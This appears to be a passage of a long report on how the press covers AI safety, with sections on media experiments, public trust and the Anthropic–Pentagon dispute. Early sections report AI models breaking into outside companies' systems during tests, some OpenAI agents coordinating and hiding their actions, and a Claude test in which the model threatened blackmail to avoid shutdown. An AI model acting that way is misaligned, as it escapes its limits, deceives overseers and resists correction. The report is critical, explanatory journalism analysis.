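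| Slashdot, September: "likely crime" | The fourth incident; its seriousness | The test; both alignment problems | Criminal guilt |

"Hacked" is a fair word, since the models got into systems without permission by exploiting weaknesses such as poor passwords. "Accessed" is accurate but weak, because anyone who opens a website accesses a system. "Escaped" fits OpenAI's incident but not Anthropic's. *5 Things To Know On Anthropic Claude Autonomous Hack* (Alspach, 2026) made a more serious mistake by attributing the escape to Anthropic. The company's post said none of its models had deliberately tried to escape.

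The word "believed" also caused trouble, though it seems more careful. A photo caption in *Claude AI breaches three firms during tests* (Moyo, 2026) stated as fact that the models "believed they were operating inside simulated environments". This oversimplified even Anthropic's July account, in which two of the three models eventually recognised that their targets were real. In September, Anthropic backed away from such claims. A reporter can avoid the problem by describing what a model wrote and did, and leaving open what, if anything, it believed.

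The Reuters article that KSL carried gave much more detail than its headline. It explained the mistake that had given the models internet access and described both alignment problems. However, it repeated Anthropic's old label of "operational failure" without saying that the company had revised its judgement, which was arguably the main news in the report. The article ended with the roughly 700 OpenAI agents that had acted together and often tried to hide what they had done. It did not mention that Anthropic had found no coordination or concealment in its own cases, so a reader could easily have confused the two companies' cases.

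The Register was also more careful in its opening sentence than in its headline. In the text that Slashdot quoted, it wrote that the incident "would qualify as a crime if perpetrated by a person". The headline omitted that condition, so it seems to treat software as a criminal.

Coverage of the other developers had similar problems. Reuters reported that an error by a testing partner had given Meta's model internet access. ABC News' *Meta says its AI model hacked another company* (2026) introduced the story by saying that the model had gone online "on its own", which suggests that the model took the initiative.

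The word "breakout" came with the Google incident, which The Wall Street Journal called the "first known breakout by Google's AI", as the link in Kerns's article shows. The headline of The News International's *Google’s Gemini hacked 3 companies in first known AI breakout* (2026) shortened this to "first known AI breakout", which was false because OpenAI had disclosed its own breakout two months earlier. The article correctly limited the claim to Gemini. Senjo M R's *Google Gemini hacked three companies in first known AI 'breakout'* (2026) had the same error in its headline, but put "breakout" in quotation marks.

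It is doubtful that Google's incident was a breakout. Moon (2026) used "escaped" in the headline, *Google Gemini also escaped its testing environment and hacked three companies*, but in the summary blamed a misconfiguration by Google's testing partner. Kerns reported that Gemini apparently took no information from the three companies.

Reporters can make the opposite mistake of treating every incident as a configuration error. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) mentions a separate case in which Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions on the live internet during tests by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body. The testers had deliberately given the model internet access, so an accidental connection does not explain the incident.

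### Television interviews

Live anchors have a few minutes to interview a guest who knows far more about the subject, and they can't check an answer before asking the next question. Short, vivid words are useful under such pressure, and in the summer of 2026 broadcasters often used "rogue". CBS News' *Meta says its AI model breached a third-party company during testing* used sober language, but CBS attached a video whose label said Anthropic claimed its models "went rogue", a claim Anthropic had not made. ABC7 San Francisco's *Meta says AI model hacked into another company's systems during cybersecurity testing* (2026) introduced a CNN report by adding Meta to "the list of companies with AI agents going rogue". The word suggests that the models had purposes of their own, but Anthropic found no sign of that in its tests.

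Recorded programmes give journalists more time, but they do not always use it to test technical claims. On 16 November 2025, Anderson Cooper interviewed Dario Amodei for CBS's 60 Minutes. His strongest questions were about motives and power. He told Amodei that critics regard Anthropic's warnings as "safety theater" and good branding. Amodei replied that people could already verify some of what the company said, while the rest would depend on the future. When Cooper asked who had elected him and Sam Altman to make such big decisions, Amodei admitted that no one had.

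Amodei's predictions received less scrutiny. He repeated his warning that AI could eliminate half of entry-level white-collar jobs and push unemployment to between 10 and 20 per cent within one to five years. When Cooper called this shocking and asked about it, Amodei gave examples of work AI already does well, such as that of junior lawyers and consultants. Those examples make some job losses plausible, but they do not show how many jobs will go or how quickly. Hearing from an economist with a different estimate would have helped viewers more than another question to Amodei.

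The programme also covered an experiment in which Claude, running a made-up company's email, threatened blackmail to avoid being shut down. It told viewers that the company was fictional and the test extreme, context that much written coverage of AI experiments leaves out. But the explanation of what had happened inside the model came from an Anthropic researcher, who described a pattern of activity there as something like panic. Viewers also had only Anthropic's word that most rival models had behaved the same way and that it had since fixed the problem in Claude.

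In April 2025, Scott Pelley interviewed Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind for the same programme. Hassabis said AI might one day help cure all disease. Pelley asked, "The end of disease?", and Hassabis answered that it was within reach, perhaps within about a decade. Pelley got a striking statement on the record but did not test it. He could have asked about clinical trials, which take years no matter how quickly a computer designs the drug.

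Journalists who don't challenge a technical claim can end up repeating an error. In 2023, 60 Minutes told viewers that a Google model had learned Bengali although nobody had trained it in the language. Margaret Mitchell, a former Google researcher, pointed out that a Google paper listed Bengali in the training data of the company's PaLM model. Consulting an outside expert before the broadcast might have caught the error.

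Anchors on live television cannot make that call, but they can respond to almost any safety claim with questions that require no technical training, such as "How do you know?" and "Who outside the company has checked?" When covering the break-ins, an anchor could have asked whether the model had forced its way onto the internet or found the connection open. A one-sentence answer would have distinguished OpenAI's incident from Anthropic's.

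### Whom people trust to explain AI safety

Americans are more willing to take guidance on AI safety from researchers than from companies, according to *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025), a survey by the Future of Life Institute, an advocacy group. In the survey, 69 per cent of adults included at least one of these groups among the sources they would trust most: AI researchers at universities, AI researchers at non-profit organisations, and international bodies. Far fewer chose AI companies or their leaders.

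Bryson Gillette's full polling report, *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025), ranks university researchers as the most trusted, followed by international bodies, non-profit researchers and independent technology journalists. One in five adults trusted nobody. That share was higher among people who had never used AI (35 per cent) and among those who knew most about what AI can do (26 per cent).

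The firm surveyed 2,000 adults from 29 September to 5 October 2025 and reports a margin of error of ±2.2 points, calculated with the formula for a simple random sample and not adjusted for weighting. It describes all respondents as randomly selected, but it reached them by text message and through an online panel, and it does not explain how people joined the panel.

The Future of Life Institute also has a stake in the result. It campaigns for strict control of advanced AI and is a non-profit that speaks about AI safety, so it belongs to one of the groups that respondents were judging. The survey described future AI, including critics' warnings of "extreme risks", and asked people to rate human extinction as a reason not to develop it. If these items came before the question about trust, as they do in the report, they may have made companies look worse.

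The most trusted source is not necessarily highly trusted. AI scientists received low ratings in the survey by Walter and colleagues, so people may prefer a university researcher to a chief executive while being wary of both.

Bryson Gillette found that people mostly get their information about AI from social media, traditional news and science communicators. University researchers usually reach the public only through these sources. Newsrooms have tended to quote industry more than academia. Quoting researchers more often would match the public's stated preference, but experiments would be needed to show whether it makes safety warnings more persuasive.

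### Who trains and pays AI reporters

Several organisations teach journalists to cover AI. The Pulitzer Center, an American non-profit that supports journalism, runs a series of courses that Karen Hao helped to design. The Tarbell Center for AI Journalism trains early-career reporters and places them in newsrooms, including NBC News and TIME. This gives newsrooms a specialist they might not otherwise be able to afford.

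Tarbell's funding has drawn complaints. Its donors have included Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), one of the largest funders of work on existential risk. Most of Open Philanthropy's money came from Dustin Moskovitz, an early investor in Anthropic. Nirit Weiss-Blatt, who writes the newsletter AI Panic, has criticised this network of funders for spreading fear of human extinction, including through journalism. Tarbell replies that its donors have no say over what fellows write and that host newsrooms keep editorial control.

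That is a good answer to the charge that donors interfere with articles, but it does less to address the worry about selection, because a programme funded by people concerned about extinction may attract reporters who already share that concern. Industry funding raises the same problem. In 2023, OpenAI gave $5 million to the American Journalism Project, which supports local news, and OpenAI has at least as strong an interest in how journalists cover AI as Open Philanthropy does.

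Publishers have large financial ties to AI developers. OpenAI has signed agreements to use material from the Associated Press, Axios, Vox Media and News Corp, which owns The Wall Street Journal. The Journal reported in 2024 that its parent company's deal could be worth more than $250 million over five years. The New York Times sued OpenAI and Microsoft in December 2023 for using its articles without permission, though it later licensed its work to Amazon. Publishers have a reason to cover a company gently if they depend on its payments and harshly if they are suing it.

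A news outlet's ownership can also matter. When 60 Minutes interviewed Amodei, David Ellison was running CBS's parent company. His father, Larry Ellison, co-founded Oracle, which sells computing power to Anthropic's rival OpenAI. A careful viewer might want to know about these ties, though they don't show that anyone influenced the interview.

Publishers usually reply that business staff negotiate the deals and have no control over reporters. They also disclose their ties to AI companies. The New York Times mentions its lawsuit in articles about OpenAI, and Vox tells readers about its parent company's agreement. Some coverage offers evidence that reporters are independent. The Atlantic published an article calling its own agreement with OpenAI "a devil's bargain", and The Verge, which Vox Media owns, ran Field's harsh judgment of Altman and Musk.

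These examples prove only that criticism is possible, because they can't include stories that editors dropped. A better test would measure how a publisher's coverage of OpenAI changed after it signed a deal, and compare that with the change over the same period at similar publishers that had not signed one.

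## What experiments show about the effect of coverage

Judging a message by the opinions of people who chose to hear it can be misleading, as a talk at Harvard University in March 2026 shows. The speaker was Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and co-author of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports surveys of the audience before and after the talk. Of about 180 people, 89 completed both surveys.

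After the event, these 89 people put the chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly severe loss of human power at 57 per cent on average. AI researchers who answered a similar question in 2023 averaged 16 per cent. The audience already averaged about 50 per cent before Soares spoke, so only about 6 points of this 41-point gap appeared during the event. Most of the rest probably reflects who chooses to spend an evening on this subject. The wording may also have contributed, since the Harvard question asked people to assume that AI companies would carry on largely unimpeded.

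Even the 6 points are uncertain. Forty people answered only the first survey, and some of them may have left unimpressed. Some who answered both may have felt pressure to agree with an author they had just heard. The talk seems to have affected newcomers most. Of the 15 people who knew a little about the subject, 9 raised their estimates, while none of the 10 self-described experts did. But both groups were very small, and there was no comparison group.

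People also choose which news they follow. Brewer, a communication researcher at the University of Delaware, found in a panel survey that people's use of technology news predicted how their support for AI changed. This is stronger evidence than a single poll, but people who read technology news may also have jobs or friends that change their minds about AI. Walter and colleagues linked media habits to ratings of AI scientists but left the question of whether the link is causal to future research.

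Random assignment solves this problem because the groups then differ only by luck, even in traits that nobody thought to measure. The estimate is simple:

effect = average answer of people who read the article − average answer of the control group

Some studies of AI warnings had no control group. In *The Effectiveness of AI Existential Risk Communication*, researchers gave all the American and Dutch participants the same treatment and questioned them before and after. The Existential Risk Observatory, a group that tries to raise awareness of such risks, took similar measurements in *AI x-risk in the news*. Participants in these studies may guess what the researchers hope to find and answer accordingly. This is a greater danger than outside events, which are unlikely to change anyone's mind in the few minutes between two questionnaires.

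### Whole articles and single sentences

In May 2024, researchers funded by Georgia State University tested the effect of a whole news article. They recruited 3,165 Americans from an online panel. After exclusions, they compared 877 people who read a mock article on AI's risks, 829 who read one on its benefits, and a control group of 1,330 who read only a one-sentence definition of AI. Both articles were about 400 words long and covered the same topics. On education, for example, the favourable article described personalised lessons, and the unfavourable one described the risk that students might no longer learn to write.

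Everyone then rated the likely impact of future AI on jobs, health care, public safety, education and quality of life, from 1 (definitely negative) to 7 (definitely positive). The unfavourable article lowered the average rating by 0.80 points and the favourable one raised it by 0.40. The unfavourable article also raised the importance people gave to federal regulation by 0.21 points on a second seven-point scale, but the favourable article had no detectable effect on it.

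The researchers also asked whether AI's benefits outweigh its risks and whether people support its further development. The published text gives the same results for both questions, +0.24 for the favourable article and −0.67 for the unfavourable one. A copying error seems more likely than coincidence, so neither pair of figures is safe to rely on.

The effect on beliefs is real, but the measured size is probably too large. The questions covered topics participants had just read about, so some people may have been repeating what they remembered. The researchers also removed anyone who spent less than 30 seconds on an article, but the control group had no article to read. The rule therefore removed impatient people only from the two article groups, which made those groups less comparable to the control group than random assignment is supposed to ensure. The 1.20-point gap between the two article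 groups does not have this weakness.

Shorter messages have had much smaller effects. In *Siri, Show Me Scary Images of AI*, Bingaman, Brewer and colleagues (2021) surveyed 1,936 American adults from a randomly recruited panel in March 2020. One group read a sentence claiming that AI could make people safer and solve many of the world's problems. A second group read a sentence claiming that AI brings many dangers and "could spell the end of humanity". A third group read both sentences, and a control group read neither.

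Support for the development of AI was 58 per cent in the control group, 59 per cent among those who read the positive sentence and 55 per cent among those who read the negative one. The control and negative groups each had fewer than 500 people, so the difference between them has a margin of error of about ±6 points, and chance could easily explain the 3-point drop. On a fuller index from 0 to 4, the positive group averaged 2.59, the control group 2.50 and the negative group 2.41. Only the difference between the positive and negative groups was statistically significant.

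Bingaman's team also varied the pictures. Photographs of menacing film robots made no difference by themselves, but pictures and text had a small joint effect. Support was lowest (2.22) among people who saw the Terminator and similar characters beside the negative sentence, and highest (2.70) among those who saw Amazon's and Apple's voice assistants beside the positive one. An editor who illustrates a safety story with a killer robot may therefore slightly strengthen the text's message.

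In *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability*, Brodeur, Cook and Valenta (2025) tested how short texts affected the views of 2,142 Americans. One text described how AI can save energy and the other how much energy it consumes. The text about consumption lowered ratings of AI's effect on the environment by 29.4 points on a scale from −100 to 100, while the text about savings raised them by 20.5. The text about consumption also raised support for stricter environmental rules for AI companies by 5.4 points.

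The table gives each effect as a share of the distance between the lowest and highest possible answers, so that effects measured on very different scales can be compared. The comparison is rough because people's answers cover more of some scales than others.

| Experiment | What people read | Outcome | Effect against control | Share of scale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Georgia State | Article on AI's risks | AI's impact on jobs, health care and other areas | −0.80 | 13.3% |
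| Georgia State | The same article | Importance of federal regulation | +0.21 | 3.5% |
| Brodeur and colleagues | Short text on AI's energy use | AI's impact on the environment | −29.4 | 14.7% |
| Brodeur and colleagues | The same text | Support for environmental rules for AI companies | +5.4 | 2.7% |
| Bingaman and colleagues | One sentence on AI's dangers | Support for AI | −0.09 (not significant) | 2.3% |

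In the first two experiments, the negative message changed beliefs about its own subject roughly four or five times as much as it changed support for regulation. This makes sense because a reader can accept that AI does harm and still doubt that government would do better. Many people also favoured regulation before they read anything. In the energy experiment, the control group averaged 42 on a scale where 100 meant very likely to support new rules.

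The result on regulation is also less certain than the result on beliefs. Brodeur and colleagues predicted the direction of the effect in advance and so counted only changes in that direction as evidence, which gave a p-value of 0.027. A p-value is the probability of a result at least this large if the text had no effect, and researchers usually treat a value below 0.05 as statistically significant. The more common test, which counts changes in either direction, would have roughly doubled the p-value to about 0.054, just above that threshold.

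In both experiments, negative texts changed beliefs about AI's impact more than positive ones did. The negative text about AI's energy use also made readers 10.5 points more pessimistic about AI's impact on humanity in general, while the positive text had no such effect. The positive energy text had the larger effect on two other questions. It raised support for subsidies for AI-enabled heating and cooling by 15.4 points, while the negative text lowered it by 6.3. It also made people more inclined to choose a thermostat with AI, a choice on which the negative text had no clear effect. The subjects of the texts may explain much of this pattern, since the positive one was mostly about efficient buildings and the negative one was about AI as a whole.

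An experiment in Germany suggests that unfavourable coverage can also change how people weigh risks against benefits. Brauner, Glawe and Ziefle (2026), in *Media Framing Moderates Risk-Benefit Perceptions and Value Tradeoffs in Human-Robot Collaboration*, had 1,150 people of working age read a favourable or unfavourable mock newspaper article about robots that work alongside people in factories. Among readers of the favourable article, perceived risks and benefits contributed separately to how highly they valued such robots. Among readers of the unfavourable article, the more risk they saw, the less any perceived benefit improved their opinion. If this applies to AI developers too, a company would gain little by answering a safety scandal with a list of its product's benefits. However, factory robots are very different from chatbots, and the participants were not judging a company.

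### Do warnings of extinction distract from present harms?

Critics of the AI industry often argue that talk of extinction diverts attention from damage AI is already doing. In Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, Tim van Erven, a machine-learning researcher at the University of Amsterdam, made this complaint about a survey of AI researchers that he regretted taking part in. He called vague notions of extinction a "smokescreen" that hides more urgent problems. Katja Grace, who led the survey, replied that at least one survey should find out whether AI researchers are worried about existential risk.

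Some critics think the distraction helps AI companies. AlgorithmWatch's *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy* contrasts AI executives with the tobacco executives of the 1950s, who responded to evidence that smoking was harmful by asking for more research. The argument is somewhat plausible, since a company might well prefer a debate about a hypothetical future machine to one about a biased product it sells today. But that motive doesn't show that people were actually distracted.

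*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three experiments with 10,800 people in total. Depending on their group, participants saw five headlines, each with a few lines of text, about AI's existential risks, its immediate harms or its benefits. A control group saw none. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of The New York Times so that the headlines would differ in topic but not in writing quality.

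Headlines about existential risk made people more likely to think AI could cause a catastrophe. On a five-point scale, the increase was 0.28 in the first study and 0.25 in the third. Concern about immediate harms did not consistently fall. In the first study, the same headlines raised people's belief that AI could cause immediate harms by 0.18 points, whereas a distraction effect would have lowered it. This increase was weaker in the third study.

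One result, contrary to the others, suggested that reading about existential risk distracts people from immediate harms. In the second study, people who read about existential risk rated the impact that immediate harms would have, if they occurred, 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. Hoes and Gilardi had registered 69 predictions across the three studies, and with that many tests, about three or four would pass the usual 0.05 threshold by chance even if the headlines had no effect. After they corrected for this, the p-value rose to 0.051, just above the threshold.

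The third study, with 4,800 people, did not reproduce the result. It found a change of 0.11 points in the other direction, well within the range expected by chance. Half of the participants in the second study were British, while all of those in the third were American, so the effect could be specific to British people, but nothing else in the results suggests this. The second study's results were also somewhat inconsistent, since people who read about existential risk rated immediate harms as less serious but, if anything, more likely.

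The experiments are good evidence that a few headlines about extinction do not make people care less about bias, misinformation or job losses. In the third study, participants in every group thought AI more likely to cause immediate harms than existential ones. The results do not settle whether newspapers and legislators give less attention to present harms because of warnings about extinction. A reporter who spends a week on a warning about rogue AI cannot spend it investigating a hiring tool, and no experiment on readers could detect the article that went unwritten. Hoes and Gilardi also asked participants directly about immediate harms, which reminded everyone of those harms in a way that reading a newspaper does not.

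### Fear, hope and personal stakes

Some campaigners worry that warnings of extinction may not persuade people to act. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, asked 1,063 Americans which of 18 messages would make them most likely to do something, such as sign a petition. In each of 15 questions, respondents saw four randomly chosen messages and picked the most and least compelling. Messages about jobs did best, messages about children also did well, and existential risk ranked last of six themes.

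This method is good at ranking messages but cannot show whether any of them changes minds. Respondents had to choose, so even someone alarmed by all four messages had to call one of them the least compelling. Trippenbach and colleagues attribute the poor result for existential risk to people's reluctance to think about death and their difficulty in grasping exponential growth. Both explanations are plausible, but the ranking did not test them. All four researchers work for organisations that campaign, advise campaigns or try to influence policy. They want to mobilise the public, so they have a reason to find out what works but also a use in mind for the results.

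Other experiments support the idea that personal stakes matter. In *Benefit–Risk Perceptions and Public GenAI Acceptance*, Ma, Lin and colleagues (2026) found that a scenario in which someone lost their own property reduced acceptance of generative AI more than scenarios about losses to society or conflicts between technology and ethics. *If trying to communicate about AI risks, make it vivid* describes an experiment in which 1,794 people in the United States, Britain and Australia each received one of several stories about AI risk. Every story increased concern, but those with identifiable victims increased it more than those with statistics. Newsrooms already prefer stories about individuals, so harms with a named victim probably get more coverage and raise more concern than risks that nobody has yet suffered.

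An experiment for a master's dissertation at Oxford compared the effects of emotional tone in articles about catastrophic risk from AI. The researcher randomly assigned 1,200 Americans to a control group or to one of three articles. The first was purely frightening, the second stressed promising efforts to reduce the danger, and the third moved from fear to hope. The frightening article raised perceived risk the most. In that group, 9 per cent of people gave existential risk the highest of seven ratings, compared with 2 per cent in the control group.

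The frightening article did not have the same advantage on policy. All three articles increased support for a federal agency to regulate AI. Average support was highest among people who read the hopeful article, although the differences between the three were too small to rule out chance. Readers of the hopeful article were also more likely to think that regulation would work, and they found the article more credible than the frightening one. The frightening article clearly did best only in increasing support for a proposed six-month pause in AI development.

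These results fit the weak link between beliefs and policy in the earlier experiments, because a reader who is frightened but sees no remedy has little reason to demand one. But they are only suggestive. The researcher wrote one article for each tone, so the articles may have differed in ways other than emotion, and later admitted to testing too many things without firm hypotheses. The researcher randomly assigned the articles, but not readers' fear or belief in regulation, so the claim that these caused the change in opinion is based on correlation.

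If hope does matter, headlines that mention the danger but not the remedy, like many of those about Amodei's call for a slowdown, would raise alarm more than they would raise support for any particular rule.

### Scientists, journalists and consensus

Americans say they would rather hear about AI safety from university researchers than from companies, but people may not find a preferred source more persuasive. Brodeur and colleagues attributed the same text about AI and energy to either a scientist or a news outlet, and the source made almost no difference. Favorable text raised people's view of AI's environmental impact by 20.4 points when attributed to a scientist and 20.7 points when attributed to a news outlet. Unfavorable text lowered it by 28.4 and 30.4 points, respectively.

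The messenger mattered for only one of the many outcomes measured, people's preference for a refrigerator with AI in it, which is about what chance would produce with that many comparisons. This is fairly good evidence that scientists and journalists are interchangeable messengers on a subject where neither has an obvious stake. It is little evidence of how people would respond to a warning from an AI developer's own chief scientist, because the experiment included no company insider, campaigner or politician.

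*How Media Coverage and Elite Communication Shape Public Opinion on AI Regulation* (Mitts and Raviv, 2024) describes an experiment closer to real news coverage. The experiment randomly varied both the content and the source of media messages on three prominent news subjects: racial bias in automated decisions, job losses to automation and the social effects of language models. The abstract describes this design but gives no results. Varying both content and source lets researchers see whether a source is persuasive on one subject but not another, as a company might be on job losses but not on its own safety record.

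*How Scientific Consensus Messaging Promotes Public Support for Socially Good AI* (2026) reports two experiments on messages about agreement among scientists. The messages increased support for AI research indirectly. People first came to think that scientists agreed, which led to more favourable beliefs and more hope, and these in turn increased support. As in the Oxford dissertation, the later steps are correlations, because only the message was randomly assigned.

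Research on climate change suggests that consensus messages may do little to change support for policy. In an experiment with 10,527 people in 27 countries, a message about the scientific consensus on global warming corrected people's estimates of scientific agreement by almost half a standard deviation. Its effect on their own beliefs about the climate was at most about a fifth as large, and it did not directly raise support for public action. Unlike climate scientists, AI researchers have no consensus on existential risk to report.

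### Does it matter if reporters say that AI "thinks"?

News reports of the 2026 break-ins said that AI models had "escaped", "gone rogue" or "believed" they were in a simulation. Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, tested whether such humanlike language changes what readers think. Between January and May 2026, they gave Americans excerpts from published articles about language models or recommendation systems, the software that suggests videos and products. In one excerpt, the humanlike version said that nobody fully understands how the models "think and make the decisions they do", while the other version referred to the mechanisms behind them.

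In the experiment, humanlike wording made little or no difference to whom people held responsible for harm, how much they feared losing control of AI, or how far they trusted safety testing. But the articles were neutral explainers and their wording was milder than "rogue", so the results do not show that calling a break-in an "escape" is harmless. When that word is inaccurate, that is reason enough to avoid it, whether or not it changes opinion.

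Hou and colleagues also gave a separate group of readers unedited excerpts from three published articles about catastrophic risks. The 97 people whose answers they kept came to see AI's effect on society less favourably. These answers were about 147,000 times more probable if opinions had changed than if they had not, a ratio called a Bayes factor. Readers also became less confident that testing can make AI safe, with a Bayes factor of about 37.

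The second result is weaker than it appears because the researchers, to avoid repetition, asked everyone one set of questions about safety testing before the reading and a different set after it. If the later questions invited more pessimistic answers, confidence would seem to fall even if nobody had changed their mind. This does not affect the comparison of humanlike and plain wording, because both groups answered the same two sets of questions, but the study had no comparison group for the alarming articles.

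The alarming articles do not seem to have changed how much responsibility people assigned to developers. When participants ranked the user, the developer and the AI system by their responsibility for a harm, the results were about three times as likely if the articles had no effect as if they had one. This is moderate evidence from a small group, and responsibility is not the same as trust. Still, it is a reason not to assume that people who become more worried about AI will automatically blame the companies that make it.

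### From the experiment to the evening news

In the experiments on news and messages, participants read what the researchers gave them, whereas people outside an experiment can skip an article. If an article like the one in the Georgia State experiment lowered its readers' opinion of AI by 0.80 points, and one adult in ten read it, the average across the population would fall by only 0.08 points. The drop could be smaller still, because real readers may be harder to influence than the participants. People who choose to read about AI safety probably know more about it than most, and at the Harvard event the people who knew most changed their minds least.

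Experiments can also underestimate the effect of news. By 2024, people in any control group had been reading and hearing about AI for more than a year, so giving participants one more article measures what that article adds, not the effect of all the earlier coverage. For the same reason, older results may not apply today. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) reported in September that people outside the AI companies increasingly heard warnings of catastrophe as a safety alarm rather than a thought experiment. Most of the experiments took place before that. A new headline about extinction might now have less effect because the idea is familiar, or a greater effect because it seems credible.

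Most of the messages were also one-sided, whereas news about a dispute usually includes a reply. Bingaman and colleagues gave one group both sentences, and its average support for AI, 2.55, was between those of the two one-sided groups. Competing messages may cancel out, but the one-sided effects were so small that this result is weak evidence of it. The Georgia State researchers name competing messages as a subject for future work.

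Nobody knows how long the effects last, because the main experiments measured opinion within minutes of reading an article. If an effect fades within days, a single story would hardly matter, although daily coverage could keep renewing the effect. Researchers could find out by questioning the same people again a few weeks later, but this costs more and some participants drop out.

The largest gap is that no published experiment appears to have randomly assigned people to read coverage of a real leadership dispute, such as Altman's firing or Musk's lawsuit. The nearest substitutes have no control group. For example, *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (Engagious, 2026) describes playing messages about AI to focus groups in July and August 2026. In such tests, participants turn a dial to show how they feel about what they are hearing. The most successful argument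 for safety rules began with current problems such as jobs and privacy, then moved to the OpenAI model that broke into Hugging Face, and ended with future catastrophe.

Engagious reports that this sequence worked with liberal and conservative men and women. That is useful to a speechwriter, but dial ratings measure whether people like a message while they listen to it, not whether they think differently afterwards. The test also cannot separate the effect of the break-in from that of the familiar complaints that came before it.

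A proper experiment on a leadership dispute would not be hard to run. Researchers could write two articles from the same facts about Altman's firing, one about who was winning and the other about whether the board could oversee the company. Two groups would each read one of these articles, and a third would read something unrelated. All three would then rate their trust in OpenAI, Google and AI developers in general. Comparing the first two groups would isolate the effect of the framing, and comparing either with the third would show the effect of reading about the dispute at all.

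The number of people needed in each group, for a four-in-five chance of detecting a real difference, is roughly

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × p(1−p) / d²

where p is the share who trust the company and d is the difference the researchers want to be able to detect. For a difference of 5 percentage points around a share of one half, this gives 2 × 7.84 × 0.25 / 0.0025, or about 1,570 people per group. Three groups would need about 4,700 people, slightly fewer than Hoes and Gilardi recruited for their third study alone.

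## Party politics and the dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon

Most Americans had no opinion of Anthropic when it refused two military uses of Claude in February 2026, but many had opinions of President Donald Trump and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth, who both denounced the company. The dispute is therefore a good case for studying whether people take their views on AI safety from politicians.

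### What each side wanted

Anthropic and the Pentagon disagreed over a contract clause. In January, Defense One (2026) reported that a new Pentagon strategy required "any lawful use" language in contracts for AI services. *Pentagon dispute bolsters Anthropic reputation but raises questions about AI readiness* (O'Brien, 2026) reports that Anthropic had a $200 million contract and, until recently, was the only leading developer approved for classified military systems. Anthropic would accept the clause only with exceptions for mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons.

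In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026) gave a different reason for each exception. He argued that surveillance law had fallen behind the technology. The government can buy records of Americans' movements and web browsing without a warrant, and AI can combine them into a detailed picture of anyone's life. He objected to weapons that choose and attack targets with no human involved mainly because he doubted their reliability. He thought they might one day be critical to national defence, and offered to help the Pentagon improve them.

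The Pentagon replied that it did not want to use AI for mass surveillance of Americans, which its spokesman, Sean Parnell, wrote was illegal, or in weapons that operate without human involvement. He objected instead to letting "ANY company dictate the terms" of operational decisions (O'Brien and Toropin, 2026, *Anthropic refuses to bend to Pentagon on AI safeguards*).

Even if neither side wanted the forbidden uses, they disagreed about how much protection the word "lawful" gives. A promise to obey the law would not stop the government from analysing data it can legally buy, which was Amodei's main example. The Pentagon's concern was also reasonable, since commanders cannot easily plan around a tool if its maker can forbid them to use it.

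Hegseth gave Anthropic until 27 February to agree. Officials threatened to label the company a supply chain risk or to use the Defense Production Act, a Cold War law, to force its cooperation. Amodei called these threats contradictory, because one implied that Claude was dangerous and the other that it was essential. They are less contradictory than they sound, because the more the military depends on Claude, the more it has to fear from restrictions it does not control. On the day of the deadline, Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Claude, Hegseth announced the supply chain risk designation, and OpenAI reached its own deal with the Pentagon.

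### Where the lawsuits stand

Anthropic sued on 9 March, and two federal courts have since ruled in opposite ways on parallel designations. Judge Rita Lin in California ruled for the company in August. *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’* (Kelley, 2026) reported that the court regarded the Pentagon's action as "unlawful retaliation". Lin found that the government wanted to make "a public example" of Anthropic for criticising it, according to *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (ABC News, 2026).

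On 25 September, the appeals court in Washington ruled two to one for the Pentagon under a 2018 law on supply chain security. Stanciuc (2026), in *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*, reported the majority's reasoning that Claude's restrictions had more than once stopped it from doing tasks that government users requested, and that the two sides had disagreed about whether the contract barred its use in a military operation then under way. Amodei had said in February that Anthropic had never objected to a particular operation. There is some tension between his statement and the majority's account, although asking what a contract allows is not necessarily an objection.

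The majority also rejected Anthropic's free-speech claim, finding that the Pentagon had acted because Anthropic refused a contract term, not because Anthropic supported AI regulation. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, arguing that a contractor that openly enforces its own limits is not the kind of risk the law covers.

Hegseth responded to the ruling by posting "Confirmed: @AnthropicAI = Supply Chain Risk". His post left out Lin's decision, which was still in effect. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling exposes American companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands (Law360, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). The request was still pending on 20 November, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the court would grant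 it, citing three major cases since 2018 in which the same court had reversed rulings that favoured the executive.

### Two polls, two weeks apart

Republicans seemed to turn sharply against Anthropic between late February and early March. Morning Consult surveyed 1,976 adults online on 25 February for the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a think tank. The survey memo, published as ITIF's *Most Americans Say Tech Companies Should Be Allowed to Set AI Limits* (2026), reports that Republicans who knew of the dispute were closely divided, with 44 per cent saying that penalising Anthropic was necessary for national security and 39 per cent calling it government overreach.

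Change Research surveyed 1,541 registered voters online from 8 to 12 March for *Voter Views on AI Companies and Military Use* (2026). It found that 62 per cent of Republicans sided with Hegseth and 14 per cent with Anthropic, while 78 per cent of Democrats sided with Anthropic and 4 per cent with Hegseth.

The table adds a more general question from Morning Consult's poll and a similar one from YouGov's *Many Americans think AI companies should be able to limit how US* (2026). A dash marks a figure missing from the pollster's summary.

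| Poll | Choice offered | Republicans for the company's side | Republicans for the Pentagon's side | Democrats for the company's side | Democrats for the Pentagon's side |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Morning Consult, 25 February, people aware of the dispute | Penalising Anthropic is overreach, or it is necessary | 39% | 44% | 57% | – |
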